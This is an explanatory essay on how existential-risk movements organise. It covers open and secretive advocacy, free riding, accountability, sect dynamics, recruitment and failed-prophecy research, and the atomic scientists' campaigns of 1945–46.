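# How Existential-Risk Movements Organise: Open and Secretive Advocacy, Accountability and Group Identity

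## Open and closed campaigns, accountability and sects: the main ideas

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Existential-risk movements warn of these risks and press governments, companies and the public to prevent the catastrophes. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb formed one of the first such movements when they began campaigning for its control in 1945. Later movements took up nuclear disarmament, ecological collapse and artificial intelligence. People disagree about how real each danger is. They also disagree about how the movements behave, and would do so even if everyone accepted the warnings.

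Groups that fear the same risk may use open or closed advocacy. In open advocacy, anyone can learn a group's aims, the people responsible and its main funders. Such a group might publish this information and ask citizens to write to their representatives. ControlAI, which campaigns in public on extinction from AI, is roughly this sort of group. Closed advocacy seeks influence through private access and keeps its talks, aims, funders or members from the public. A closed group might find people who share its fear and help them become advisers to ministers and legislators, without telling the ministers why it wants them there. Fellowships that place staff in government offices raise the question of how much the host office knows.

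The reasoning behind closed advocacy long predates AI. In a chapter reprinted in Dawson's *Cults and New Religious Movements*, the sociologist Roy Wallis described religious groups of the 1960s and 1970s that condemned the existing social order and held the millenarian expectation that it would soon be transformed. Wallis argued that because these groups believed the final struggle was so near, they could not hope to change the world by converting people one at a time, so they courted people with power. The Unification Church, founded in Korea by Sun Myung Moon, tried to make some of its members advisers to prominent American politicians, and critics came to regard its religious mission as a front for political aims. Any group that thinks time is short, religious or not, has some reason to focus on influencing a few officials rather than building a mass movement.

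### Why a catastrophe that has not happened is hard to organise around

If a campaign helps to prevent a nuclear war, everyone alive benefits, including people who contributed nothing to it. Economists call this benefit a public good because nobody can keep others from enjoying it, and one person's share takes nothing from anyone else's. A free rider is someone who enjoys what a group produces without contributing. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that we should expect free riding. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, quotes his central claim that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". Olson allowed exceptions for very small groups, coercion, and special devices that make contributing worthwhile.

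Suppose that every £10 given to a campaign buys a penny's worth of safety for each of a million people. One gift then produces £10,000 of safety, of which the giver receives one penny. If all million people gave, each would end up £9,990 better off. A purely self-interested person would still keep the £10, because their choice doesn't affect whether others give.

Free riding tends to worsen as a group grows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Free Rider Problem*, David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but that a thousand will each look for a way to leave the expense to the rest. Olson concluded that in a democracy, small, tightly knit interests tend to prevail over large, loose ones. For existential risk, this probably means that a few firms or agencies that profit from a dangerous technology can out-organise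 the billions who bear the risk, but also that a small network of worried people can achieve more than one would expect from its size.

Many of the people with the most to lose do not exist yet. The same encyclopedia entry uses the example of climate change, where living people do not make themselves worse off by passing the harms of their consumption to later generations. Among individuals, this makes the problem "worse than" a free-rider problem. Extinction is a mixed case, because a war next year would kill the living, which gives them a selfish reason to prevent it, but much of the loss would be lives that never began.

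The nature of the danger creates two further difficulties. First, members cannot see whether their work has succeeded. If no war happens, a disarmament campaign cannot tell how much of that is due to its own efforts, to deterrence or to luck, whereas a trade union that wins a pay rise can point to the payslip. Second, movements get no direct feedback on what works. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths every year and drop whatever fails to reduce them, but extinction would happen once and leave nobody to learn from it. Movements therefore rely on substitutes such as near misses, expert opinion, laws passed or members recruited, and a group can easily start to pursue the substitute for its own sake. Religious groups that name a date make a prediction that can be checked. Pitchford, Bader and Stark, in *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements* (2001), note that a failed prophecy tends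 to disappoint or anger members, and that some groups never recover from it. A movement that gives no date avoids that shock, but it also loses one of the few events that could show it to be wrong.

A state can fence off a resource or punish people who do not contribute. A voluntary movement mostly cannot, so it relies on private rewards and its members' feelings. Olson's "by-product" solution was to attach a private benefit to membership, as unions do with discounted insurance. In a movement, the benefit might be friends, training, a career or standing among people one admires. People also contribute so that they and others will think well of them, although the experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites found that this motive weakens as groups grow. Fear of being the "sucker" who contributes while others ride free discourages people from contributing. Sociologists of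 religion have argued that strict churches deal with free riders by demanding so much that half-hearted people stay away.

Olson's thesis is too strong as a prediction about every group, since people do march, donate and go to prison for causes that benefit everyone. Ostrom's research on shared fisheries, pastures and similar resources showed that groups can govern themselves without state control or private ownership when certain conditions hold. One of those conditions is reliable information, which people trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe tend to lack.

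### Three kinds of secrecy

Critics often call a group secretive without saying what it hides, and the differences matter a great deal.

The mildest kind of secrecy is private talk among known people, such as a cabinet meeting behind closed doors or a scientific conference without reporters. Outsiders know who took part and roughly why, but not who said what. This privacy helps people change their minds and reach agreement. But it also prevents anyone from holding a particular member responsible for the outcome, as the German sociologist Georg Simmel noticed in the early twentieth century in the committees of the US House of Representatives.

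A group can also conceal its aims or funders even when its staff and office address are public. This most directly harms the people the group deals with. A minister who does not know that an adviser belongs to a campaign, for example, cannot take that into account.

A clandestine group, the most secretive form of closed advocacy, conceals who belongs to it. Simmel's example was the Omladina, a Czech secret order that came to light in a trial in 1893. Its members chose a "thumb", who picked four "fingers"; the fingers chose another thumb, who picked four more, and so on. The first thumb knew all the other thumbs, but they did not know one another, and each finger knew only the fingers under the same thumb. Arresting anyone except the first thumb could therefore expose only a small part of the order.

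A group can practise one of these without the others. An eighteenth-century German student order, the Amicisten, swore its members to silence about names and ceremonies but stated its purpose in its statutes. A modern lobby group may list every employee but no donors. Confusing the three lets critics treat a closed seminar as a conspiracy, and lets groups defend hidden funding with arguments about candour that support only private discussion.

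Simmel was interested more in how keeping secrets affects people than in what the secrets contain. A secret gains value because others are excluded from it. Those who hold it feel distinguished, and outsiders readily assume that anything hidden must be important. Members of a secret group must trust one another to keep quiet, and one careless moment can break that trust. They are hard to replace and a quarrel could lead to betrayal, so they have strong reasons to settle their differences. The group comes to take up more of a member's life than an open association with the same purpose would. It often admits newcomers in stages, so the least tested know the least, and it tends to concentrate authority at the centre.

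Secrecy also frees a group from having to argue that its aims serve society as a whole. Open groups, however selfish, have to keep making that argument, which limits what they can do. Outsiders are suspicious of secret groups, sometimes only because they are secret. When the Orange societies in England avoided public discussion in the early nineteenth century, people inferred that they were planning to use force.

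Simmel thought secrecy suited young and weak ideas under hostile rulers, as with the early Christians, and he expected groups to shed it as they grew stronger. His evidence was a collection of historical examples, from druids to criminal gangs, and he made no systematic comparison with open groups. One of his own examples complicates the claim that secrecy unites a group. Persecution drove the Waldensians, a Christian movement, into hiding in the thirteenth century. Unable to assemble, they split into branches that were often hostile to one another. Simmel blamed the lack of a strong centre, which would mean that secrecy unites only groups that have one.

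### Who can call a movement to account

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The word is often used more loosely, to mean little more than "well behaved". The consequences can include bad publicity or a ruined career as well as legal penalties. The forum need not impose them, but they must be possible, or the actor is only supplying information. Bovens also denied that transparency is enough, because a group can publish everything it does without any particular body examining it.

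Bovens was writing about European public institutions. His definition needs some adapting for a campaign group, which has no public authority and doesn't owe most people an explanation. Once adapted, it gives a practical test of who can see what the group did, who can question the group about it, and who can impose a consequence.

Four kinds of forum matter most for movements.

- **Members** usually see the most. They can leave, and some can vote out the leadership, but leaving is a weak threat when a member's friends and salary depend on staying.
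- **Funders** can demand reports and stop paying. Where one donor supplies most of the money, the group may answer to that donor and to hardly anyone else.
- **The public**, mainly through the press, can question and shame a group once it knows the group's aims and the names of the people responsible.
- **Courts** can compel evidence and punish, but they deal with broken laws. A foolish strategy is usually outside their reach.

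The adviser network from the opening example might be accountable to its funders, who may know everything, but not at all to the minister or the voters. A clandestine group can also escape the courts while it stays hidden.

Even a willing forum may struggle to find the right person to question. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is unclear who is responsible for it. Accountability can fall on the organisation, its head, any member, or each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens thought that holding any member accountable for the whole organisation was hard to reconcile with modern moral intuitions, yet outsiders often treat movements this way, blaming thousands of people for the act of one. The problem is worse in loose networks that have no headquarters or membership list.

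Accountability in this sense also involves judging past actions, which is difficult when the catastrophe a movement wants to prevent has not occurred. A forum can check how the movement spent its money, whether its claims were honest, how it treated its members and whether it kept the law, but not whether it prevented the catastrophe.

### Group identity, sects and the trouble with "cult"

Collective identity is members' shared sense of being a "we" with common aims and a common way of life. It partly solves the free-rider problem, because people who feel they belong do not want to let the others down. Boundary formation means drawing a line between insiders and outsiders by language, conduct, belief or trust. Most groups draw such a line, but they differ in how sharp it is and how they treat criticism from outsiders.

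According to the sociologist Eileen Barker, whose work Harvey discusses in *Abuse in New Religious Movements*, a new religion made up mostly of first-generation converts tends to hold its beliefs with enthusiasm, keep members apart from the world and divide people into "us" and "them". Wallis described how this kind of boundary can protect a belief from evidence. When passers-by were rude to members selling literature in the street, the members could take the rudeness as proof that the world was evil. Pitchford and colleagues observe that many groups set out to become large and later decide that they are a "saving remnant", and that it takes a careful timeline to tell whether the new attitude caused their slow growth or rationalised it.

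Sociologists have long used the terms "church" and "sect" to describe how groups stand apart from their surroundings. In Max Weber's distinction, people are born into a church but choose to join a sect. The theologian Ernst Troeltsch borrowed the terms but shifted the emphasis to compromise with the world, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Church-Sect Theory*. In 1929 H. Richard Niebuhr, another theologian, made the two types the ends of a scale and studied how groups move along it. In the 1960s the sociologist Benton Johnson reduced the scale to one variable, which was whether a group accepts its social environment, as a church does, or rejects it, as a sect does.

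The word "cult", from the Latin *cultus* (worship), is older than these typologies. Harvey cites scholars who link its use as a label for bad religion to Protestant attacks on the Mormons and other new movements in the mid-nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, sociologists made it a technical category alongside church and sect. Pitchford and colleagues adopt the version that Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge proposed in 1979, in which a church is a conventional religious organisation that supports the norms of the society around it. A sect is a deviant organisation with traditional beliefs and practices, typically one that broke away from a church. A cult is a deviant organisation with new beliefs and practices, invented or imported. The labels therefore depend on place. The Hare Krishna movement is a sect in India and a cult in France, and Catholicism is a cult when missionaries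 first bring it to a non-Christian country.

Critics have called the scheme vague and tied to the Christian West. Johnson's variable, a group's tension with its surroundings, is the useful part for secular movements because it applies whether or not the group believes in a god. "Sect" here means a demanding group in high tension with society and is not meant as an insult.

In everyday speech, however, "cult" is an insult. Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024), in *The C Word*, point out that scholars do not agree on what it means, and suggest asking what the speaker means. One speaker has in mind a controlling environment, another a deceitful leader, and another just a theology they dislike. Harvey reports another objection, that the word denies members' agency and has sometimes helped to justify excessive force by governments, as in the 1993 siege of the Branch Davidians at Waco, Texas. Richardson,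 in *Definitions of Cult*, discusses proposals to keep the word out of court proceedings.

The case for using the word "cult" has some merit. Researchers in "cultic studies", a field with close ties to psychology and counselling, value the word's negative force because they use it to identify manipulation and coercion wherever they occur, including in street gangs and terrorist groups. Thomas and Graham-Hyde accept that the word can help survivors of abuse describe what happened to them, and Harvey concedes that scholars who avoided it also tended to neglect former members' testimony. Critics can avoid the word without endorsing a group, but they then have to say what the group did, such as cutting members off from their families or punishing them for asking questions, and other people can check those claims.

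The same questions apply to physicists in 1945 and AI campaigners in 2026. How did the group recruit and keep people? What did it do openly, and what did it hide? Who could hold it to account? How did it distinguish itself from outsiders?

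## How demanding groups recruit and keep members

Sociologists who watched people join demanding groups found that recruits often became friends with members before they believed the group's doctrine.

### Joining through friends

Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, followed the first American members of the Unification Church, a Korean millenarian movement that expected God to restore the world to the condition of Eden by 1967. They disguised the church's name. It had five fully committed American converts when it moved to a West Coast city at the end of 1960, and more than 150 adherents by the end of 1964. Lofland and Stark observed it closely from early 1962 to mid-1963. They also interviewed converts' families and workmates, and people who took an interest but never joined. By mid-1963 they counted 21 converts and had full information on 15.

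Lofland and Stark proposed seven conditions for conversion, each of which narrowed the pool of possible recruits. Three concerned the person's life before meeting the group. Future converts felt some acute and lasting frustration, tended to see their problems in religious terms, and had begun to search for a new faith because ordinary churches had disappointed them. The other four concerned the encounter itself. The person had reached a turning point, such as a failed business or the end of a degree, then formed a bond with a member, and had nobody outside the group close enough to dissuade them. People who met these six conditions became "verbal" converts, who sincerely professed the belief but did little about it. The seventh condition, daily contact with committed members, turned them into "total" converts, who gave the group their wages and spare time.

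Several converts became attached to members while they still found the doctrine implausible. As Lofland and Stark put it, "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". The original American group was a set of friends: three housewives who lived near one another, the husband of one of them, and his workmate. They professed belief for months, but gave themselves to the cause only after the group's missionary moved into one of their homes. Ties to outsiders could be just as effective at preventing conversion. One newly married student was close to converting, but his wife could not accept the group. He rushed into a gathering in tears to announce that he was leaving, although he still thought the message was probably true and took months to stop believing it.

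The group recruited covertly, mainly by sending members to other groups' religious gatherings to pose as fellow seekers. A recruit could therefore grow fond of a member before learning why that member was there.

The evidence for the full model is weaker than its fame suggests. Lofland and Stark built the model from the same converts whose behaviour it explains, so its good fit to those cases is weak evidence that it is right. They also had to rely partly on converts' own accounts of their earlier lives. McKinnon, who returned to the study decades later, stressed that people reconstruct their biographies when they convert, and new converts have good reason to remember their past as miserable.

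Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the model on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement from Japan whose American members did not live communally. David Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half, and the two also analysed 504 testimonies from its newspaper. The members recalled about three personal problems each from before they converted, and 69% recalled a spiritual one, such as a lack of purpose. This is weak evidence of acute frustration, because problems were also common among other Americans. In a 1957 survey, roughly 41% of American adults reported marital problems and 75% reported problems in raising children. Snow and Phillips found little support for the model as a whole, but concluded that conversion was very unlikely without a personal bond and intensive interaction. According to Breschel, Lofland later maintained that he had never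 meant the model for wider use.

Also in 1980, Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson compared recruitment across a range of movements. Every group except the Hare Krishna had recruited more than half its members through friends or relatives, and several had recruited over 90% that way, according to *Networks and Religion* (2014). Nichiren Shoshu was known for approaching strangers on the street, yet only 18% of the 330 members in one of Snow's samples had joined through a stranger. Snow attributed this to members keeping their outside friends, whom they could go on inviting. A communal group that asks members to cut their ties soon runs out of friends to invite and has to put much more effort into recruiting strangers.

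*The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) reported wide agreement among scholars that personal networks are key to understanding who takes part in movements. But *Cracks in the Network Conversion Paradigm* (2012) presents data on new religions in which networks were not always the main point of contact, and in which the main route into the movement changed as it aged. According to *Patterns of Movement Recruitment*, scholars of politics emphasise dense networks, whereas sociologists of religion emphasise people with few ties to hold them back from joining. These findings seem compatible if recruitment depends on the balance between ties to the group and ties that compete with it.

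A study of the American civil rights movement provides a better comparison because it includes people who nearly took part. In the summer of 1964, the Freedom Summer project brought volunteers, many of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to help black residents register to vote. Three participants were murdered within ten days, and the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict records another death and hundreds of bombings, beatings and arrests by the end of the summer. The sociologist Doug McAdam obtained the application forms of 720 people who went and 241 who withdrew. All of them had believed in the project enough to apply, so support for the cause could not by itself explain who went.

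McAdam found three main differences between the applicants who went and those who withdrew. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. He argues that shared values dispose a person to take part, while past activism and supportive friends get the person to act on those values. Friendships were not randomly assigned, however, and unusually determined applicants may have been more likely to make activist friends in the first place. Even so, comparing participants with people who withdrew is much more informative than studying only converts' life stories.

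Taking part may also have deepened commitment. McAdam later followed up 212 participants and 118 people who had withdrawn. According to Solidarities' *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*, he argued in his book on the project that the summer radicalised the northern volunteers, who then helped create the wider activism of the 1960s.

### When the flood did not come

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the most famous study of how groups keep members after a central prediction fails, claimed that the failure can strengthen members' commitment. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials had sent her messages warning of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and promising that flying saucers would rescue the believers beforehand. The three psychologists and several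 paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

The followers practised a password ("I left my hat at home") and removed the metal from their clothes. On 20 December they gathered at Martin's house, and she sent them out to the yard more than once to meet a saucer, but none came. Early the next morning she produced a new message, which said that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. Members who had refused most interviews now contacted the newspapers themselves.

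Festinger and his colleagues explained this with what became the theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with one another or with what they have done. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's two most important followers, had lost his job for promoting the prophecy. If it was false, he had lost the job for nothing. He could reduce the discomfort by holding on to the belief, and winning converts would help, because a belief seems more credible when more people share it. Festinger and his colleagues predicted this response only in people who were deeply convinced, had taken steps that were hard to undo, and had fellow believers around them.

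The University of Michigan unsealed Festinger's papers in early 2025, according to the history site Bunk. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with those papers and with 1950s UFO magazines, and concludes that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it.

The book's argument depends on the group having recruited little before the flood date and much more afterwards. But Kelly found that Martin and the Laugheads had been spreading her messages since the spring. They placed letters in a magazine and announced a book, and Martin complained that the police were watching her because of her work with high-school students. The researchers' notes describe a long session with five teenage boys before the flood date as "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids". The book also treated similar events differently depending on when they happened. A cemetery-plot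 salesman who called in early December heard more than an hour of teaching, which the book counted as part of a period of minimal recruitment. An air force sergeant who called on 18 December heard more than an hour and a half, which the book used as an example of the surge.

The notes also show that the researchers shaped the group and supplied much of the social support whose effects they were supposed to be observing. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him that he was a favourite son of God. When the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help, and Laughead replied with a speech about why he could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after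 this. Another observer invented a prophetic dream about a flood and faked automatic writing, a practice in which spirits supposedly guide the hand.

In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. The group broke up, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prediction.

Kelly's evidence about the early recruiting and the interference is strong, since much of it comes from the researchers themselves. His claim that the believers gave up the prophecy is harder to establish. He found no record that the Laugheads ever recanted, and he infers that they stopped believing it largely because they did not promote it afterwards, which could also reflect embarrassment. They and Martin still believed in messages from space and later studied such messages together in Latin America. Kelly replies that only belief in the specific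 prophecy counts, because *When Prophecy Fails* applied that standard to earlier movements. *The Debrief*, quoted in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025), reported that Kelly had exposed clear ethical breaches but that not everyone thought he had overturned the older view. A commenter in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on the rationalist forum LessWrong, noted the irony that, if Kelly is right, the psychologists made a bold prediction, saw it fail, and then campaigned vigorously to spread their theory.

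Kelly's challenge concerns one case, and dissonance theory has also been tested in many experiments. For movements, other failed prophecies are more useful evidence. Hardyck and Braden studied a Pentecostal group in 1962 and did not find the burst of recruiting that the theory predicted. According to Kelly's summary of later research, Balch and colleagues found in 1983 that a failed prediction made a Baha'i group smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions harmed recruitment.

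Whether groups survive a failed prophecy is more contested. J. Gordon Melton in 1985 and Lorne Dawson in 1999 both concluded that many do. Melton argued that outsiders focus on the failed date and overlook the group's wider beliefs, which allow members to reinterpret the prediction and carry on. Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, objected that scholars mostly study groups that survived. Of the five groups Melton offered as survivors, Kelly found that two had disintegrated at once, one had lost many members, and another's fate could not be verified. In the published case studies, the most common outcome was that the group ended.

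Some groups have survived failed predictions, however. The leader of the Baha'i group set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995. *How Prophecy Succeeds* (Chryssides, 2010) traces in detail how the Jehovah's Witnesses have changed their calculations of the last days over several periods. Kelly argues that groups do better after a failure if they base their predictions on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if they depend on a leader's revelations. Members can then abandon a failed interpretation and still trust the Bible.

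There is now little support for the claim that a failed prediction makes a group stronger and keener to recruit. There is good evidence, however, that some committed members keep their wider worldview and that some groups survive the failure.

### Why strictness might help

Some groups keep people committed for decades without predicting a date for any dramatic event. In *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994), the economist Laurence Iannaccone used the free-rider problem to try to explain why churches that ask a great deal of their members often seem livelier than those that ask little.

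A church service is better for everyone there when people sing, know one another and turn up in bad weather. Churches can't easily discourage free riding by rewarding effort, because enthusiasm is hard to measure. They could count attendance, but paying people to attend would attract those who wanted the money.

Iannaccone argued that a church can instead make outside activities harder for its members. It can forbid alcohol, require unusual dress or discourage friendships with outsiders, and these rules are fairly easy to check. They help the church in two ways, even though they look wasteful because giving up alcohol does not itself improve a service. They deter half-hearted people, who would give up the most outside the group and gain the least from belonging. They also lead those who remain to spend more time in the group, since the rules have made the rest of life less attractive.

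Suppose a group has ten committed members, who each give ten hours a week, and ten casual members, who give none, so the average is five hours. Each hour of that average is worth 2 points to a committed member and 1 to a casual one. The group then adopts a rule that takes 3 points from each committed member and 12 from each casual one. Leaving is worth zero points.

| | Before the rule | With the rule, if everyone stays | After the casual members leave |
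|---|---|---|---|
| Average hours | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Benefit to a committed member | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Benefit to a casual member | 5 | −7 | 0 |

The casual members leave because they would lose more than they gain by staying. Average effort among the remaining members rises to ten hours. Each committed member now gets 20 points from the group and loses 3 to the rule, ending up with 17 instead of 10. These figures leave out the committed members' own effort, which is ten hours in both cases and so doesn't affect the comparison.

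The rule has to be severe enough to drive out every casual member. If it took 7 points from each of them, the first few would leave, but their departure would raise the average and make the group more attractive to the rest. Once only four were left, the average would be about 7.1 hours, and those four could accept the rule and keep free-riding. If it took 12 points, even a single casual member among ten committed ones would get only about 9.1 points and would be better off outside. But if the rule took more than 10 points from each committed member, they would be worse off than before it was introduced.

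The drawback is that the group is now half the size. The casual members have lost 5 points each, and the group has lost whatever else they contributed. They probably had the most friends outside the group, and new members tend to come through such friendships. They were also the most able to tell the leaders they were wrong, because they had less to lose by leaving. Those who remain may take their new agreement as a sign that they are right, even though it is partly due to the others leaving.

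The total effort in the example is also the same before and after the rule, at 100 hours. This matters little to a congregation, whose members care about who they worship with. But a campaign to change a law may need signatures, votes and small donations from people who will never do more. It would gain from strictness only if the remaining members worked harder or coordinated better.

### Objections and the test of the communes

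Iannaccone supported his model with surveys of American churchgoers. Members of stricter denominations attended more often, gave more money and belonged to fewer outside organisations. Critics can object that this shows only that devout people choose strict churches. The model already accounts for much of this, because it holds that strict rules sort people as well as increase their commitment. But the surveys don't establish how much each effect contributes.

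Another objection is that strict churches may have grown for other reasons. Conservative Protestant churches in the United States grew relative to more liberal ones during the twentieth century, and many people credited their strictness. Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde calculated in 2001 that higher birth rates and earlier childbearing explained about three-quarters of the shift. This seriously weakens strictness as an explanation of church size, but is weaker evidence against the claim that strictness makes each member more committed.

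The rules can also drive away people who would have contributed. How much someone gives up by following a rule depends on what they have outside the group, which is an imperfect guide to how much they would contribute. The newly married student in Lofland and Stark's study believed the message but left because of his wife. A defender of the model can answer that successful strict groups provide substitutes for what they forbid, such as a social life and help in hard times, so that committed people can stay. But these substitutes work better for a lonely recruit than for a happily married one.

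Finally, the model can hold even if believers rarely describe their rules as a way to keep out free riders and instead say, for example, that God forbids alcohol. If groups that happen to have demanding rules last longer, such groups will become more common whatever their members believe about the rules. The argument is then a claim about survival, which researchers can check against groups that failed as well as groups that lasted.

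In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), the anthropologist Richard Sosis and the psychologist Eric Bressler examined whether communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer. They collected historical records on 83 nineteenth-century American communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, and counted the sacrifices and restrictions each imposed. These included giving up alcohol, meat or private property, following rules on dress or sex, and limiting contact with outsiders. Communes suit this question because they depended on shared work, their members could usually leave, and most communes collapsed.

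The religious communes demanded more than twice as many sacrifices from their members as the secular ones did. The religious communes that demanded more tended to last longer, as the model would suggest, but the number of sacrifices made no detectable difference to how long the secular communes lasted.

Sosis and Bressler had not expected this result. To explain it, they drew on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who argued that treating a rule as sacred makes it seem necessary and puts it beyond ordinary argument. Members of a religious commune who have to give up meat may believe that God requires it, while members of a secular commune can ask what the rule is for. If the answer is that it tests commitment, they may reasonably propose an easier test.

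Other explanations are possible. Secular communes made fewer demands, so their demands varied less and any effect would have been harder to detect. Many followed economic theories that may have worked badly, and stricter rules would not have kept them out of debt. Among religious communes, the causation could also run the other way, since a commune that survives for fifty years has more time to accumulate rules, and to leave records of them, than one that fails within two years. And 83 communes from one country and one century are a narrow basis for conclusions about modern campaigns, whose members mostly keep their own homes and bank accounts. Still, the result counts against assuming that a secular movement can last longer by copying a church's strictness, which might drive away casual members without making the movement more durable.

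## The atomic scientists: a public campaign and private conferences

Over twelve years, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb tried to reduce its danger through secret memoranda, a public campaign and private meetings with Soviet colleagues. Some took part in all three. Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, drafted the best-known memorandum, edited the campaign's magazine and sat on the committee that ran the private meetings.

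### Secret warnings in 1945

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, worked at several secret sites. The Chicago laboratory had done much of its share by 1945, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that its scientists had more time and distance to reconsider the bomb than their colleagues elsewhere. On 2 June the physicist Arthur Compton briefed them on the findings of the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on the bomb. Nine days later seven of them, led by the Nobel Prize-winning physicist James Franck, finished a report on the bomb's political consequences.

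In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind knew nothing about. They argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because foreign scientists already understood the basic physics. They also argued that having more bombs than a rival would not make the country safe, since a rival that feared being outgunned might strike first. They therefore favoured an international agreement, and warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries less willing to trust an American offer of one. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead, before representatives of all the United Nations.

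To readers who thought an agreement was impossible, they argued that the first use of the bomb would start an arms race, and that the United States should delay that race for as long as it could while extending its lead. They guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

Very few people could read the Franck Report at first. The copy in the US National Archives is number two of six, and its cover carries a warning that showing it to an unauthorised person is a crime. Compton took the report to Los Alamos and gave copies to Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, who sat with him on the Interim Committee's scientific panel. On 16 June the panel advised that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Before Rabinowitch published the report in 1946, the Manhattan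 Project required him to make eight changes. For example, the original described the bomb as a million times more destructive than a German rocket, and a censor changed this to a thousand.

One member of Franck's committee, the physicist Leo Szilard, then tried to reach President Truman. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and had refused them. Szilard sent an early version to Los Alamos and to Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In his cover letter, according to *On July 4, 1945*, he argued that the project's staff had a greater responsibility because the public was uninformed and they "alone are in a position to form an opinion". Employees of AI companies have since made a similar argument about themselves. Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed the final version on 17 July. Some accounts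 give more than 180 signatures, probably because they include the other sites.

The petition had to go up the chain of command. According to the Nuclear Museum, it went from Szilard to Compton, then to Kenneth Nichols, and then to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, who had long disliked Szilard. Groves kept it until August. An assistant to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it.

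The two warnings failed for different reasons. Qualified people had read Franck's proposal and still preferred to use the bomb, whereas the petition never reached Truman. A better channel might have got the petition to him, but it probably wouldn't have changed his mind, since his advisers had already recommended using the bomb.

The scientists were accountable to Groves, who could question and punish them, but they could not make him explain why he had held on to a petition addressed to the president. The press and the public knew too little to ask, and nobody outside the project knew enough to test the scientists' claim to be acting on the public's behalf.

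### The public campaign of 1945 and 1946

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 made the bomb's existence public, so the scientists could argue about its future openly. They soon opposed the May-Johnson bill, which grew out of the Interim Committee's draft and would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic research, with a large role for the military. According to a history of the *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, scientists who breached the bill's secrecy rules could have faced ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. On 3 October, Truman called for the bill's speedy passage.

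Staff at Chicago and Oak Ridge held meetings about the bomb during the war, and afterwards scientists formed local groups at laboratories and universities across the country. In November 1945 several of these groups founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Early in 1946 it opened a headquarters in Washington to coordinate the groups, which it describes as having "sprung up spontaneously". At its height the federation had about 3,000 members.

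The atomic scientists recruited through existing ties, much as the religious and civil rights movements did, but their ties came from work. A physicist at Oak Ridge could hear the argument from a colleague down the corridor. The members had also shared a secret for years, and many felt responsible for what they had made. The encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists* estimates that roughly 90% of the Manhattan Project's scientists supported the federation's mission. Membership required little sacrifice, since they kept their jobs and their other friends. Profession separated insiders from outsiders, and the press reinforced this distinction by writing with some awe about the men who had made the bomb.

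The federation had useful allies. Rabinowitch edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which members of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, and Albert Einstein headed the small Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. Pacifist groups and supporters of world government also publicised the danger.

The scientists disagreed about the May-Johnson bill. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two leading scientific administrators of the war, testified for it, as did Groves. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer also found the bill acceptable, although Oppenheimer and perhaps the others had misgivings. Most of the resistance came from the staff at Chicago and Oak Ridge.

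Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival bill that put atomic energy under civilian control and favoured spreading scientific information. Groves objected to its weak security provisions and to civilian custody of the weapons. A spying case in February 1946 led Congress to tighten the secrecy provisions. The Senate approved the bill on 1 June, the House passed it by 265 votes to 79 in July, and Truman signed it on 1 August as the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act.

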